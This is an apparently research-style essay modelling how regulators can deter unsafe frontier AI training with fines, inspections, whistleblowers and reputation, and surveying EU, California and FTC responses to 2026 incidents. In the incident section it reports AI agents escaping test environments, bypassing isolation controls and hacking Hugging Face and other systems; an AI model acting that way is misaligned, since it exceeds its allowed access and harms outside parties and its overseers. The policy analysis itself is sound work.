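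Suppose the expected harm of 6 in the invented example represents a 6% chance of a disaster costing 100. If the law makes the lab liable for all the harm but the lab has assets of only 10, it expects to pay 0.6, so it would not spend 1.5 on safeguards to avoid liability. A penalty for the violation itself can deter the lab more effectively, because the lab may have to pay whether or not a disaster happens. If the chance of detection is 50% and punishment is certain after detection, a fine above 3 would deter the lab, and the lab could afford to pay it.

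An established lab can afford a fine set as a percentage of turnover, but such a fine has little effect on a new lab. In Europe, fines would be capped at €15 million for a lab that has raised several billion dollars from investors but has no sales yet, since 3% of turnover exceeds that amount only when turnover is above €500 million. In California, SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and the same lab would not count as one unless a related company had enough revenue. Without such a company, it would owe no civil penalties under SB 53, however dangerous its model.

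A fine that bankrupts a lab might force it to abandon its training run. The regulator would then lose much of what a stop order would have destroyed, so it has the same reasons to hold back from imposing the fine. It could, however, let the lab pay in instalments or allow a buyer to finish the model.

### Models below the threshold

A penalty can apply only if the law covers the model. The state laws define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. Legislators chose computing power because it was easy to count and had correlated fairly well with capability.

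On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than additional computing power to recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of the size of the company's training runs had typically been too high.

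The threshold for training compute weakens the state laws considerably. If even one Anthropic model exceeded it, the company still counts as a frontier developer and must publish a framework. But SB 53 requires a summary of catastrophic risks only before the release of a new frontier model. It also requires incident reports only for frontier models and encourages them for smaller ones. A lab could therefore release its most capable model without having to give California a risk assessment, if it trained the model efficiently enough to stay below the threshold. The statute does count compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (later stages of training) as well as the original run, so some models may cross the threshold late.

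Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned in January 2025 that these thresholds would fail if capability stopped depending on the scale of pretraining. He expected developers to run short of training data and turn to models that reason at length before answering. Kaplan emphasises better algorithms, but the legal result is similar. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations in 2026, and that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Those forecasts may also be too high if they rest on public estimates of training runs.

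Regulators differ in how easily they can respond. The European Commission can apply the strictest rules to a model below the threshold and exempt one above it. New York's regulators can issue rules that shape how their law works, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

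### Why a regulator might not inspect

A regulator also has to find violations, and its threat to look for them may not be credible. As in the inspection game, a regulator that expects full compliance has no reason to pay for inspections.

The invented example can show how much the public loses from this. Suppose an inspection costs the regulator 0.4 and always reveals a violation, and the only consequence of being caught is a repair order. The regulator and the lab each choose without seeing the other's choice. Each cell gives the lab's profit, then the value to the public, both over the whole run.

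| Invented example | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Lab complies | 1.5, 2.1 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| Lab violates | 1, 1.6 | 3, −2 |

No cell is stable, so in equilibrium both sides randomise, and each side's probability has to leave the other indifferent.

Let m be the probability that the lab violates. The regulator gets 2.1 − 0.5m by inspecting and 2.5 − 4.5m by not inspecting. These are equal when

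m = 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.1.

Let p be the probability that the regulator inspects. The lab gets 1.5 by complying and 3 − 2p by violating, and these are equal when p = 0.75. So the regulator inspects three quarters of the time, and one lab in ten still violates. The public gets 2.05 on average.

If the regulator could commit to inspecting slightly more than 75% of the time, the lab would always comply. The public would then get 2.5 minus about 0.3 for inspections, or 2.2. The regulator would inspect only slightly more often than before. The improvement of 0.15 comes from the lab knowing that the regulator will keep inspecting even though it finds nothing.

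Michael Graetz, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde (1986) applied this reasoning to taxes in *The Tax Compliance Game*. They made the tax authority a player that sees a return and then decides whether an audit is worthwhile, rather than treating the audit rate as fixed. They also assumed that some taxpayers are honest out of habit, while others cheat if it pays. The published safety reports of AI labs resemble tax returns because a careless lab and a careful one can both submit a reassuring document.

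In the invented example, an industry's reputation for honesty can protect its least honest labs. Suppose half of all labs would comply whatever the incentives. The regulator still inspects only if it expects at least one lab in ten to violate, so the other half violate 20% of the time and the overall rate stays at 10%. If 95% of labs were reliably honest, the regulator would stop inspecting, and the remaining 5% would violate every time without being caught.

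Deterrence also depends on how reliably inspections detect violations. If an inspection revealed a violation only 60% of the time, even a lab certain of being inspected would expect to pay only 1.2 for late repairs, less than the 1.5 it saves, so it would always violate. A fine above 0.5 would restore deterrence in this case. The state penalties are far below that amount, while the AI Act's maximum for a lab of Anthropic's size is nearly twice that amount.

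### Powers to look inside a lab

The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has by far the strongest powers of inspection. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a model to check compliance when the lab's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. The July regulation lets the Commission demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. That access can include everything the lab's own employees can see. The Commission may also require the lab to switch off logging so that it can't see what the evaluators test.

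Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that refusing an evaluation is punishable in itself. This makes the threat more credible because the Commission can fine a lab for keeping evaluators out without proving that the model is dangerous. But Article 92 says only that the AI Office "may" conduct evaluations, after consulting a board of member states, and nothing commits it to a regular schedule.

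Evaluations this thorough need people who could earn much more at the labs. The Commission can appoint outside experts and keep a standing list of them, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with the lab, or with any other provider, in the previous 12 months. In a small field, that could rule out many of the best candidates. Governments and labs also compete for the same people. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives labs' safety reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

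California's bodies have much weaker powers. SB 53 assigns the collection and review of reports to the Office of Emergency Services and lawsuits to the attorney general, but it gives neither the power to test a model or enter a lab. The attorney general would have to rely on the state's general powers of investigation. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law's approach as "trust but verify" and argue that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

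New York's law requires large developers to pay proportionate shares of the operating expenses of the office that administers it, according to the State Senate's text. Illinois will charge similar fees. Inspections would still take resources, but with fees funding the office, a legislature could not quietly end them by cutting its budget.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois went further, becoming the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 2028 every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days and send it to the attorney general.

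A compulsory audit solves the commitment problem in the inspection game because the auditor comes every year, whether or not anyone expects to find a violation, and the lab pays for the audit. However, METR cautions that these audits check whether a lab followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. An auditor could confirm that a lab wrote a risk assessment and miss that the assessment was wrong. A yearly audit may also come long after a training run of three to five months has ended, when the regulator faces a difficult choice between repairs, forbearance and withdrawing a finished model.

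### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Regulators can also learn of incidents from companies' own reports. California requires labs to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice, a detailed guide to complying with the AI Act, have between two and 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

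These deadlines do little to reveal unsafe training. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Training a model without promised safeguards is not an incident. However, labs must send California a quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally, which could alert officials to a problem before a model is released.

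A lab also has to be willing to report its own violations. In the invented example, reporting a violation would bring a repair order costing $2 billion, while hiding it would risk a further penalty of $1 million. The duty to report therefore gives the lab almost no extra incentive to do so unless someone else is likely to reveal the incident. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that after one incident in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post.

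Employees may be a better source, because they can see a violation while the run is under way. SB 53 bars labs from retaliating against staff responsible for handling safety risks who report a substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. As long as the employer is a frontier developer, the protections also cover dangers from any foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose one), including models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which the rest of the statute leaves out.

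Illinois has similar rules, and METR notes that one provision does not specify who may receive a report, so it may protect people who go to the press. The European AI Office runs a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI companies. It also accepts complaints from the public and from businesses that build on general-purpose models.

Whether tips deter labs depends heavily on how reliable the tips are. Suppose employees report half of all violations, and 5% of compliant labs are also reported by mistake. The regulator inspects after every tip, because most tips are true. But tips alone give a violator only a 50% chance of being caught, and deterring a lab requires a 75% chance. The regulator must therefore also inspect some labs that nobody has reported. These labs are less likely to be in violation, so the regulator will inspect them only if violations are more common overall.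 In equilibrium, the rate of violations rises from 10% to about 17%.

If employees report 80% of violations instead, the result reverses. The regulator can then rely on tips alone, following up about 94% of them, and fewer than 1% of labs violate the rule. Modest whistleblower protection may therefore achieve little, or even make a regulator complacent, but protection strong enough to make reports nearly certain could deter almost every lab that expects a repair order to follow.

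## What regulators did after AI agents hacked outside companies in 2026

AI agents are systems that use a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) analyses these four incidents.

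These incidents were failures in testing, and no authority has found that either lab trained a model unlawfully. The official responses are therefore only indirect evidence of whether a regulator would stop a training run. They are better evidence of whether regulators will act against a leading lab at all, and they are the closest real example so far of a violation node.

### Questions from the European Commission

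The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on August 2, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed the hack. It had spent the previous year in technical talks with AI companies about how they assess and reduce risks. It called these talks "a first tool of choice" and planned to continue them, using its formal powers where talks were not enough.

Reports differ on when the first formal requests for information went out. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies before the AI Office, dates them to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That date fits Euractiv's August 26 article, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. *EU droht KI-Anbietern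 mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) says only that the requests went out at the end of August, to more than 30 companies, but according to Euractiv, those companies received questions about copyright.

The safety questions covered model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring of models after release. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received the questions, but did not say which. She said the Commission had not sent requests to every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some. It was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may not have received a formal request in August.

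When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before. But Regnier did not define an extreme case, so his statement did not commit the Commission to any action.

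On the same day, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal report of the attack. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be to qualify. The spokesperson said only that the AI Office knew of the attack and was in contact with OpenAI. If OpenAI had a duty to report the attack, the AI Office's response was forbearance, at least for the time being.

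The European Commission took more formal steps in October. On October 9 its scientific panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the Commission. Both labs had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not answering.

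By early December the Commission had still not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that it was preparing to do so that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission itself confirmed only that it had asked both labs for information and was assessing their replies.

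Proceedings could lead to required fixes as well as a fine. Before the Commission orders a lab to reduce a risk, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the lab can offer commitments. The Commission can then make these binding, so the lab helps write the requirements it must follow.

The Commission may also find that it has no case. The AI Act exempts research, and both labs' agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers such research. An exemption that covers testing might also cover much of what happens during training.

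### California's lawsuit

California's SB 53, a law written for frontier labs, did not usefully cover the hack, in which agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face. Under the law, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. An incident can also qualify if it results from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

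A lab can also violate SB 53 by breaking its own published safety framework. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of ignoring its internal policies, but an SB 53 penalty could not exceed $1 million per violation. He based his case on two older and broader laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public-nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

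Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in September. It served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and announced the subpoena the next day in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The summary of the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) refers to the company's "unsafe experiments" and says the public should not have to pay for protection against them.

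The details are in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. They are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Bonta alleges that:

- OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, while assuring the public that it kept strict control.
- It missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the hack, that agents had already escaped.
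- It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- It told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.
- It answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

According to California's complaint against OpenAI, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

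Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it is "experimenting with and training its models". This allegation is the one most directly about unsafe training. A court that accepted it could require safeguards during development, although no California statute prescribes them.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri says California's suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Meta and Google have confirmed that their own models entered real companies' systems during tests. Pusateri also says OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

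Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI end the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also seeks restitution, any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. In the game's terms, he has asked for a repair order with a fine. The order would change how OpenAI works, which is much milder than ending its development of new models.

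The size of the fine depends on how the court counts violations.

| Hypothetical way of counting | Violations | Penalty for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported to the state | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Number needed to reach $200 million | 40,000 | $200 million |

The last row uses the earlier rough figure for what a lab might gain by skipping safety work. The hack alone would not amount to 40,000 violations under any obvious way of counting. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled its customers, and a court could quickly exceed that number if it counted each misled customer as a violation.

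Forfeited profits could exceed the penalties, but it is hard to say how much a company earned by testing its models carelessly. Even if the state could calculate that gain exactly, taking it back would not deter a lab that expects to escape detection some of the time. If the state detects a violation with probability p and then takes back the gain G, the lab still keeps (1 − p)G on average. The public knew of at most a third of the incidents that OpenAI allegedly admitted to investigators. If the state had relied on public disclosures alone, it would have had to take about three times the gain from each known incident to remove the incentive.

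Other states have responded more cautiously to the hack. A coalition of 15 demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. At least eight states had already sued the company, but those suits were over harm to children and adults who used its chatbot.

California has more to lose than most of them. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) describes concessions that Bonta's office negotiated in October 2025, when OpenAI was changing its corporate structure. OpenAI promised to prioritise safety and to stay in California. A state that bargains to keep a company is unlikely to want it shut down, yet a year later Bonta was willing to sue OpenAI, with incomplete information and even though the company could afford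 years of litigation. This is evidence against the models in which regulators give up simply because enforcement is expensive.

### Subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has only gathered information. *IA hors de contrôle* (Rochefort, 2026) reported on October 1 that the FTC was examining whether OpenAI and Anthropic had played down the risks of their agents. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

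Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic acknowledged that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force the company to change how it designs its models, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The FTC is more likely to require design changes directly than to impose fines, because it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it seeks an order that requires the company to change, and it can seek penalties if the company breaks that order.

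The FTC's inquiry and part of California's case depend on what the labs told the public. A lab could protect itself from such claims by testing more carefully, or just by promising less. Promising less would not protect it from California's nuisance claim, because a dangerous activity can be a nuisance whatever the company said about it.

### How well the game fits

In the invented example, the regulator orders repairs, collects a fine only if it has a further reason to, and never issues a stop order. The next table compares this with what the three authorities had done by early December 2026.

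| Authority | Actions | Response so far | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Talks, formal requests for information, a public reminder that it can recall models | Information | Formal proceedings, binding commitments, a fine |
| California attorney general | Investigation, subpoena, lawsuit | Information, then a request for repairs and money | A court order, penalties, surrender of profits |
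| FTC | Subpoenas, demands for testimony | Information | An order to change practices |

None of the regulators had withdrawn a model, ended a training run or collected any money over the hacks. California's lawsuit fits the prediction best. In his complaint, Bonta describes AI's potential public benefits, including scientific breakthroughs and economic growth, and argues that developers can deliver them only if they work safely. A regulator with that view wants to keep the model and remove the harm, which a repair order does.

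The game did not include requests for information, because its regulator knows everything once it detects a violation. Suppose instead that the regulator in the invented example knows of a violation but thinks the flaw is equally likely to be repairable or unrepairable. If it orders repairs at once, it gets 6 when the flaw is repairable and 0 when it isn't, because the lab can't comply and the run ends. The average is 3. Forbearance yields 2. If the regulator investigates first, it can order repairs when the flaw is repairable and forbear when it isn't, for an average of 4. Investigating therefore raises its expected payoff by 1, so it should investigate first unless the delay would reduce that payoff by more than 1.

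A lab learns little from such questions, however, because regulators send them both when they are preparing a case and when they hope the problem will go away.

One earlier episode fits the game less well. In June 2026, before the hack of Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their newest models after cybersecurity reviews by the Trump administration, according to Paris Guardian's *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review*. Cornelißen describes the restrictions on two of Anthropic's models as American blocks, so Anthropic may have had little choice. The US government has more to lose from stopping an American lab than California or the European Commission does, yet it held back finished models. But the labs kept those models and could offer them more widely later. The episode makes a threat of delay more credible, but it doesn't show that a government would destroy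 a model.

### Other explanations for the restraint

Regulators might have behaved the same way even if the game were wrong. Two of the three had no obvious power to issue a stop order. The FTC used its general authority over unfair or deceptive practices, and Bonta had to persuade a judge that existing laws cover a new kind of accident. So their restraint doesn't show that they preferred repairs to a shutdown.

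The European Commission is a better test because it can request the withdrawal of a model and fine a lab that refuses. But OpenAI's agents that hacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models. Withdrawing the company's products from the European market would have hurt customers without fixing the failure in how it tested its models. A regulator could have decided against a withdrawal even if it did not fear American trade retaliation.

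Regulators' limited time to act may also explain part of the record. Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the hack, which is fast for a case of this size. By early December, the Commission had held its powers for only four months, and it has up to five years after a violation to impose a fine. The AI Office may also be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the group Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

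But lack of time can't explain why the Commission took no urgent action, because since August 2 it has been able to order interim measures before it opens proceedings. Either it doubted that it could meet the legal conditions or it didn't think such measures were worthwhile. Even California's pace would be too slow for a regulator that wants to stop a training run. If a run as long as GPT-4.5's began when the regulator learned of a problem, it could finish before the regulator reached a court.

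Finally, the known harm was small. Hugging Face said that the intrusion affected no customer-facing models, datasets or applications apart from the five datasets, and that the agents seemed to be looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. Bonta alleges more serious incidents, including attacks on foreign government databases that hold health information. A regulator in the game acts on the harm it expects in future, and more than 80 losses of control would be evidence that the next one could be worse. Officials and voters may still find it hard to support a drastic penalty for harm that has not happened yet.

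These explanations are compatible with each other and with the game. A clear test would need a regulator with the power to stop a run and a lab that has caused, or is about to cause, serious harm through a flaw it cannot repair. The 2026 cases lack at least two of these conditions. They support the prediction that regulators turn first to information and repairs, but they are much weaker evidence of what would happen if repairs were impossible.

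### What the labs did before any penalty

OpenAI began making fixes without being ordered to. In an August 26 report, it acknowledged that its models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. It said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring.

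By September 11, OpenAI was also calling for binding national safety rules, a reversal according to Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). It asked California to strengthen SB 53 too. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic joined Microsoft and Mistral in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety, an initiative of French President Emmanuel Macron. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French group CeSIA objected that the pledge lacks enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Shutdown mechanisms make a stop order technically easier to obey, but they don't make regulators more willing to issue one.

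Fear of enforcement may have contributed to all this, but the timing suggests it was not the only reason. OpenAI announced its repairs before Bonta opened his formal investigation and before the Commission sent the October requests. The company also had other reasons to act, since the agents had broken into its own systems and customers might not trust a company that couldn't control its agents.

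In the game, a lab that expects a repair order loses nothing by making the repairs first. The repairs cost 2 either way in the invented example, and once the flaw is gone, the regulator has only the fine left to decide on. A lab that feared a repair order would therefore probably make repairs early, but so would one that simply wanted its test environments to work.

Fear of the existing law is a less likely explanation for OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53, because the law's largest penalty is trivial for the company. OpenAI may have wanted a stronger law because it would also bind competitors, and firms can gain from such a rule, as in the model by Laufer and colleagues. It may also have expected stricter rules after the hack and wanted to help write them. In either case, OpenAI was responding to possible future laws, and it would care about their penalties only if it expected someone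 to impose them.

The dispute over information is more directly relevant to enforcement. If Bonta's allegations are true, OpenAI repaired its test environments quickly but disclosed only a third of the incidents to the public and gave investigators few details. A lab that expected a repair order and a fine might act this way, because it would have to make the repairs eventually, while each further incident it described could count as another violation.

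## Why a regulator might punish at a loss

In the game so far, one regulator deals with one lab once. If nobody can repair the flaw and the expected harm is below 8, the regulator lets the run finish. Real regulators will deal with the same few labs for years, so a stop order that loses money today could still be worthwhile if it makes later runs safer.

### The value of the next run

In the invented example, after a violation the regulator gets 2 if it forbears and 0 if it issues a stop order, so it loses 2 by stopping the run. Over a whole run, the public gets 2.5 if the lab trains safely and −2 if it doesn't. The public therefore gains 4.5 from each later run that the stop order makes safe.

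Suppose the game repeats without end, with one run in each period. Labs comply as long as the regulator has stopped every violation it found. If it ever forbears, all labs violate from then on, and the regulator then has no reason to stop any of them. Let δ be the value the regulator places on the next period relative to the present one. A payoff of 1 in every later period is worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). A stop order yields 0 now and 2.5 in each later period, while forbearance yields 2 now and −2 in each later period. The regulator prefers the stop order if

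4.5 × δ/(1 − δ) > 2,

which simplifies to 6.5δ > 2, or δ > 0.31. The labs have no reason to depart from the pattern either. A lab that expects a stop order if the regulator catches it loses 0.5 on average by violating and earns 1.5 by complying.

An agency that expects another large run within a year would have to be extraordinarily impatient to value it at less than 31% of the present one. The argument also doesn't require the labs to remember leniency for long. If they violated the rule for only two runs after the agency let a violation go unpunished, before complying again, the threshold would be 33%. If they violated it for only one run, the threshold would be 44%.

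Repetition does even more to make fines credible. When the flaw is repairable, a repair order with a fine slightly above 1 would deter the lab. Collecting the fine lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.1, but a lab that complies is worth 2.5 more to the public than one that gambles on avoiding a repair order. The regulator would therefore collect the fine if it valued the next period at least 4% as much as the present one.

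The regulator stops the run if δ is greater than L/(L + G), where L is the loss from stopping this run and G is the expected gain on each later run.

| Invented example | Loss now | Expected gain per later run | Threshold for δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2 | 4.5 | 31% |
| Stopping also loses 3 in competition with China | 5 | 4.5 | 53% |
| Later labs have a 25% chance of learning about forbearance | 2 | 1.125 | 64% |
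| Stopping this run costs ten times as much | 20 | 4.5 | 82% |

In another, much worse equilibrium, labs expect the regulator to forbear whatever it did in the past. They all violate the rule, and because a stop order would not change that expectation, the regulator forbears. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, write that this multiplicity of equilibria "plagues" work on endlessly repeated games. A regulator above the 31% threshold can sustain deterrence if labs already expect it to punish, but the calculation can't explain why they would.

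### The chain-store paradox

The argument from repetition also fails if everyone knows which run will be the last. Selten showed this in 1978 with a story about a chain store, retold in Trockel's *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (1986). The store has a branch in each of 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If the competitor does, the store either shares the market or starts a price war. The store earns 5 in a town it has to itself, 2 in a town it shares and 0 in a price war.

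Common sense suggests that the store should fight the first few competitors to deter the rest. If it fought seven of them and the next nine stayed away, it would earn 45 from those nine towns, compared with 40 from sharing all 20. But in the last town no competitors are left to deter, so the store shares the market. The competitor in the 19th town knows that a price war there could not affect what happens in the 20th, so it expects the store to share there too. The same reasoning applies to the 18th town and so on back to the first, so every competitor enters and the store never fights. Selten called this a paradox because he found deterrence more plausible than his own proof.

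A regulator with a known last run has the same problem. It will not issue a stop order in the last run, because the order would lower its payoff by 2 and there is no later lab to deter. The last lab expects this and violates the rule, so punishing the lab before it would deter no one either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier run. Every lab therefore violates the rule, however patient the regulator is and however many runs remain.

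### A small doubt about the regulator

Selten's proof requires the store's payoffs to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, identify this assumption as the source of the paradox. In their model, the store always earns more by sharing a market than by fighting, but competitors think it might be following a simple rule of fighting everyone. Kreps and Wilson instead assume that competitors see a small probability that the store enjoys fighting.

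Suppose labs think there is a 10% chance that the regulator is strict and stops every violation it finds, even when doing so leaves it worse off. Otherwise, it is an ordinary regulator with the invented payoffs. As before, a lab complies if it thinks a detected violation has at least a 43% chance of drawing a stop order. If we ignore discounting, we can solve the game by working backward from the last run.

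1. **One run left.** An ordinary regulator forbears. The lab puts the chance of a stop order at 10%, so it violates.
2. **Two runs left.** If an ordinary regulator forbears, it reveals that it isn't strict, and the last lab violates. If it stopped every violation, a stop order would reveal nothing, and the last lab would violate anyway. So it stops about 15% of the violations it finds. A stop order then raises the last lab's estimate that the regulator is strict from 10% to 43%, and the lab complies often enough to repay the regulator's loss of 2. Counting both types of regulator, the chance of a stop order is about 23%, so the lab with two runs left still violates.
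3. **Three runs left.** An ordinary regulator would now stop about half of the violations it found. The total chance of a stop order is 54%, so the lab complies.
4. **Four or more runs left.** An ordinary regulator would stop every violation it found, because forbearing once would make all the remaining labs violate. The labs comply, so it never has to.

An ordinary regulator therefore imitates a strict one for most of the game. With n training runs left, a lab complies if it believes the probability that the regulator is strict is greater than 0.43ⁿ.

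| Runs left (invented example) | Smallest doubt that deters the lab |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.6% |
| 9 | 0.05% |

In Kreps and Wilson's example, a chance of one in a thousand is enough when more than ten rounds remain. Their model also requires a minimum level of patience, which is again 31% for the invented numbers. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more when the firm expects to use it often and cares more about the future. They also show that as the doubt shrinks towards zero, a fight can still deter effectively, although fights become very rare.

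A threat may be credible even to labs that know the regulator would rather not carry it out. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that a similar equilibrium can exist when every competitor knows the store would rather share the market, as long as none is sure that the others know. For example, a lab might learn from former officials that an agency would rather not stop training runs. It could still expect a stop order if it thought the agency wanted to deter other labs that might not know this.

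The weakest part of these models is their assumption of a small doubt about payoffs. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the right small uncertainty, and they concede that game theory is no help in choosing it. Trockel accepts that such doubts are realistic in most markets, but thinks that assuming them avoids Selten's puzzle instead of solving it. He shows that deterrence can work even when payoffs are known, if the store chooses its response to each competitor before it learns whether that competitor has entered. This result is of little help to a regulator, which can reconsider after it discovers the violation.

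### How well frontier AI fits

A regulator can deter labs even if there are few large runs. If labs see a 10% chance that it would punish at a loss, they are deterred until the last two runs. At 1%, they are deterred until the last five. If the forecast of about 30 models above the state laws' threshold by 2027 is right, a regulator that punishes now could preserve deterrence for many later runs.

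A change of government may be a bigger problem. Suppose a regulator serves a fixed four-year term, a large run comes up every six months, and labs ignore what its predecessor did. If labs see a 10% chance that the regulator is committed to punishing even at a loss, they comply in the first six of the term's eight runs, but at 1% they comply in only the first three. Labs would see very little chance of such a commitment from a new administration that had promised to leave AI companies alone. A lab could also postpone a risky run until the end of the term. An agency whose members leave at different times has no obvious last run, and its reputation may outlast any one government.

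Labs can build reputations too, because the same few labs train most frontier models. Kreps and Wilson analyse a store that repeatedly faces the same competitor, when each side suspects that the other might never give in. Both keep fighting at a loss, as in the game of chicken, until one backs down. A lab might likewise persuade a regulator that stop orders were useless by seeming willing to sacrifice several runs. Competitors that play only once have little reason to bluff like this.

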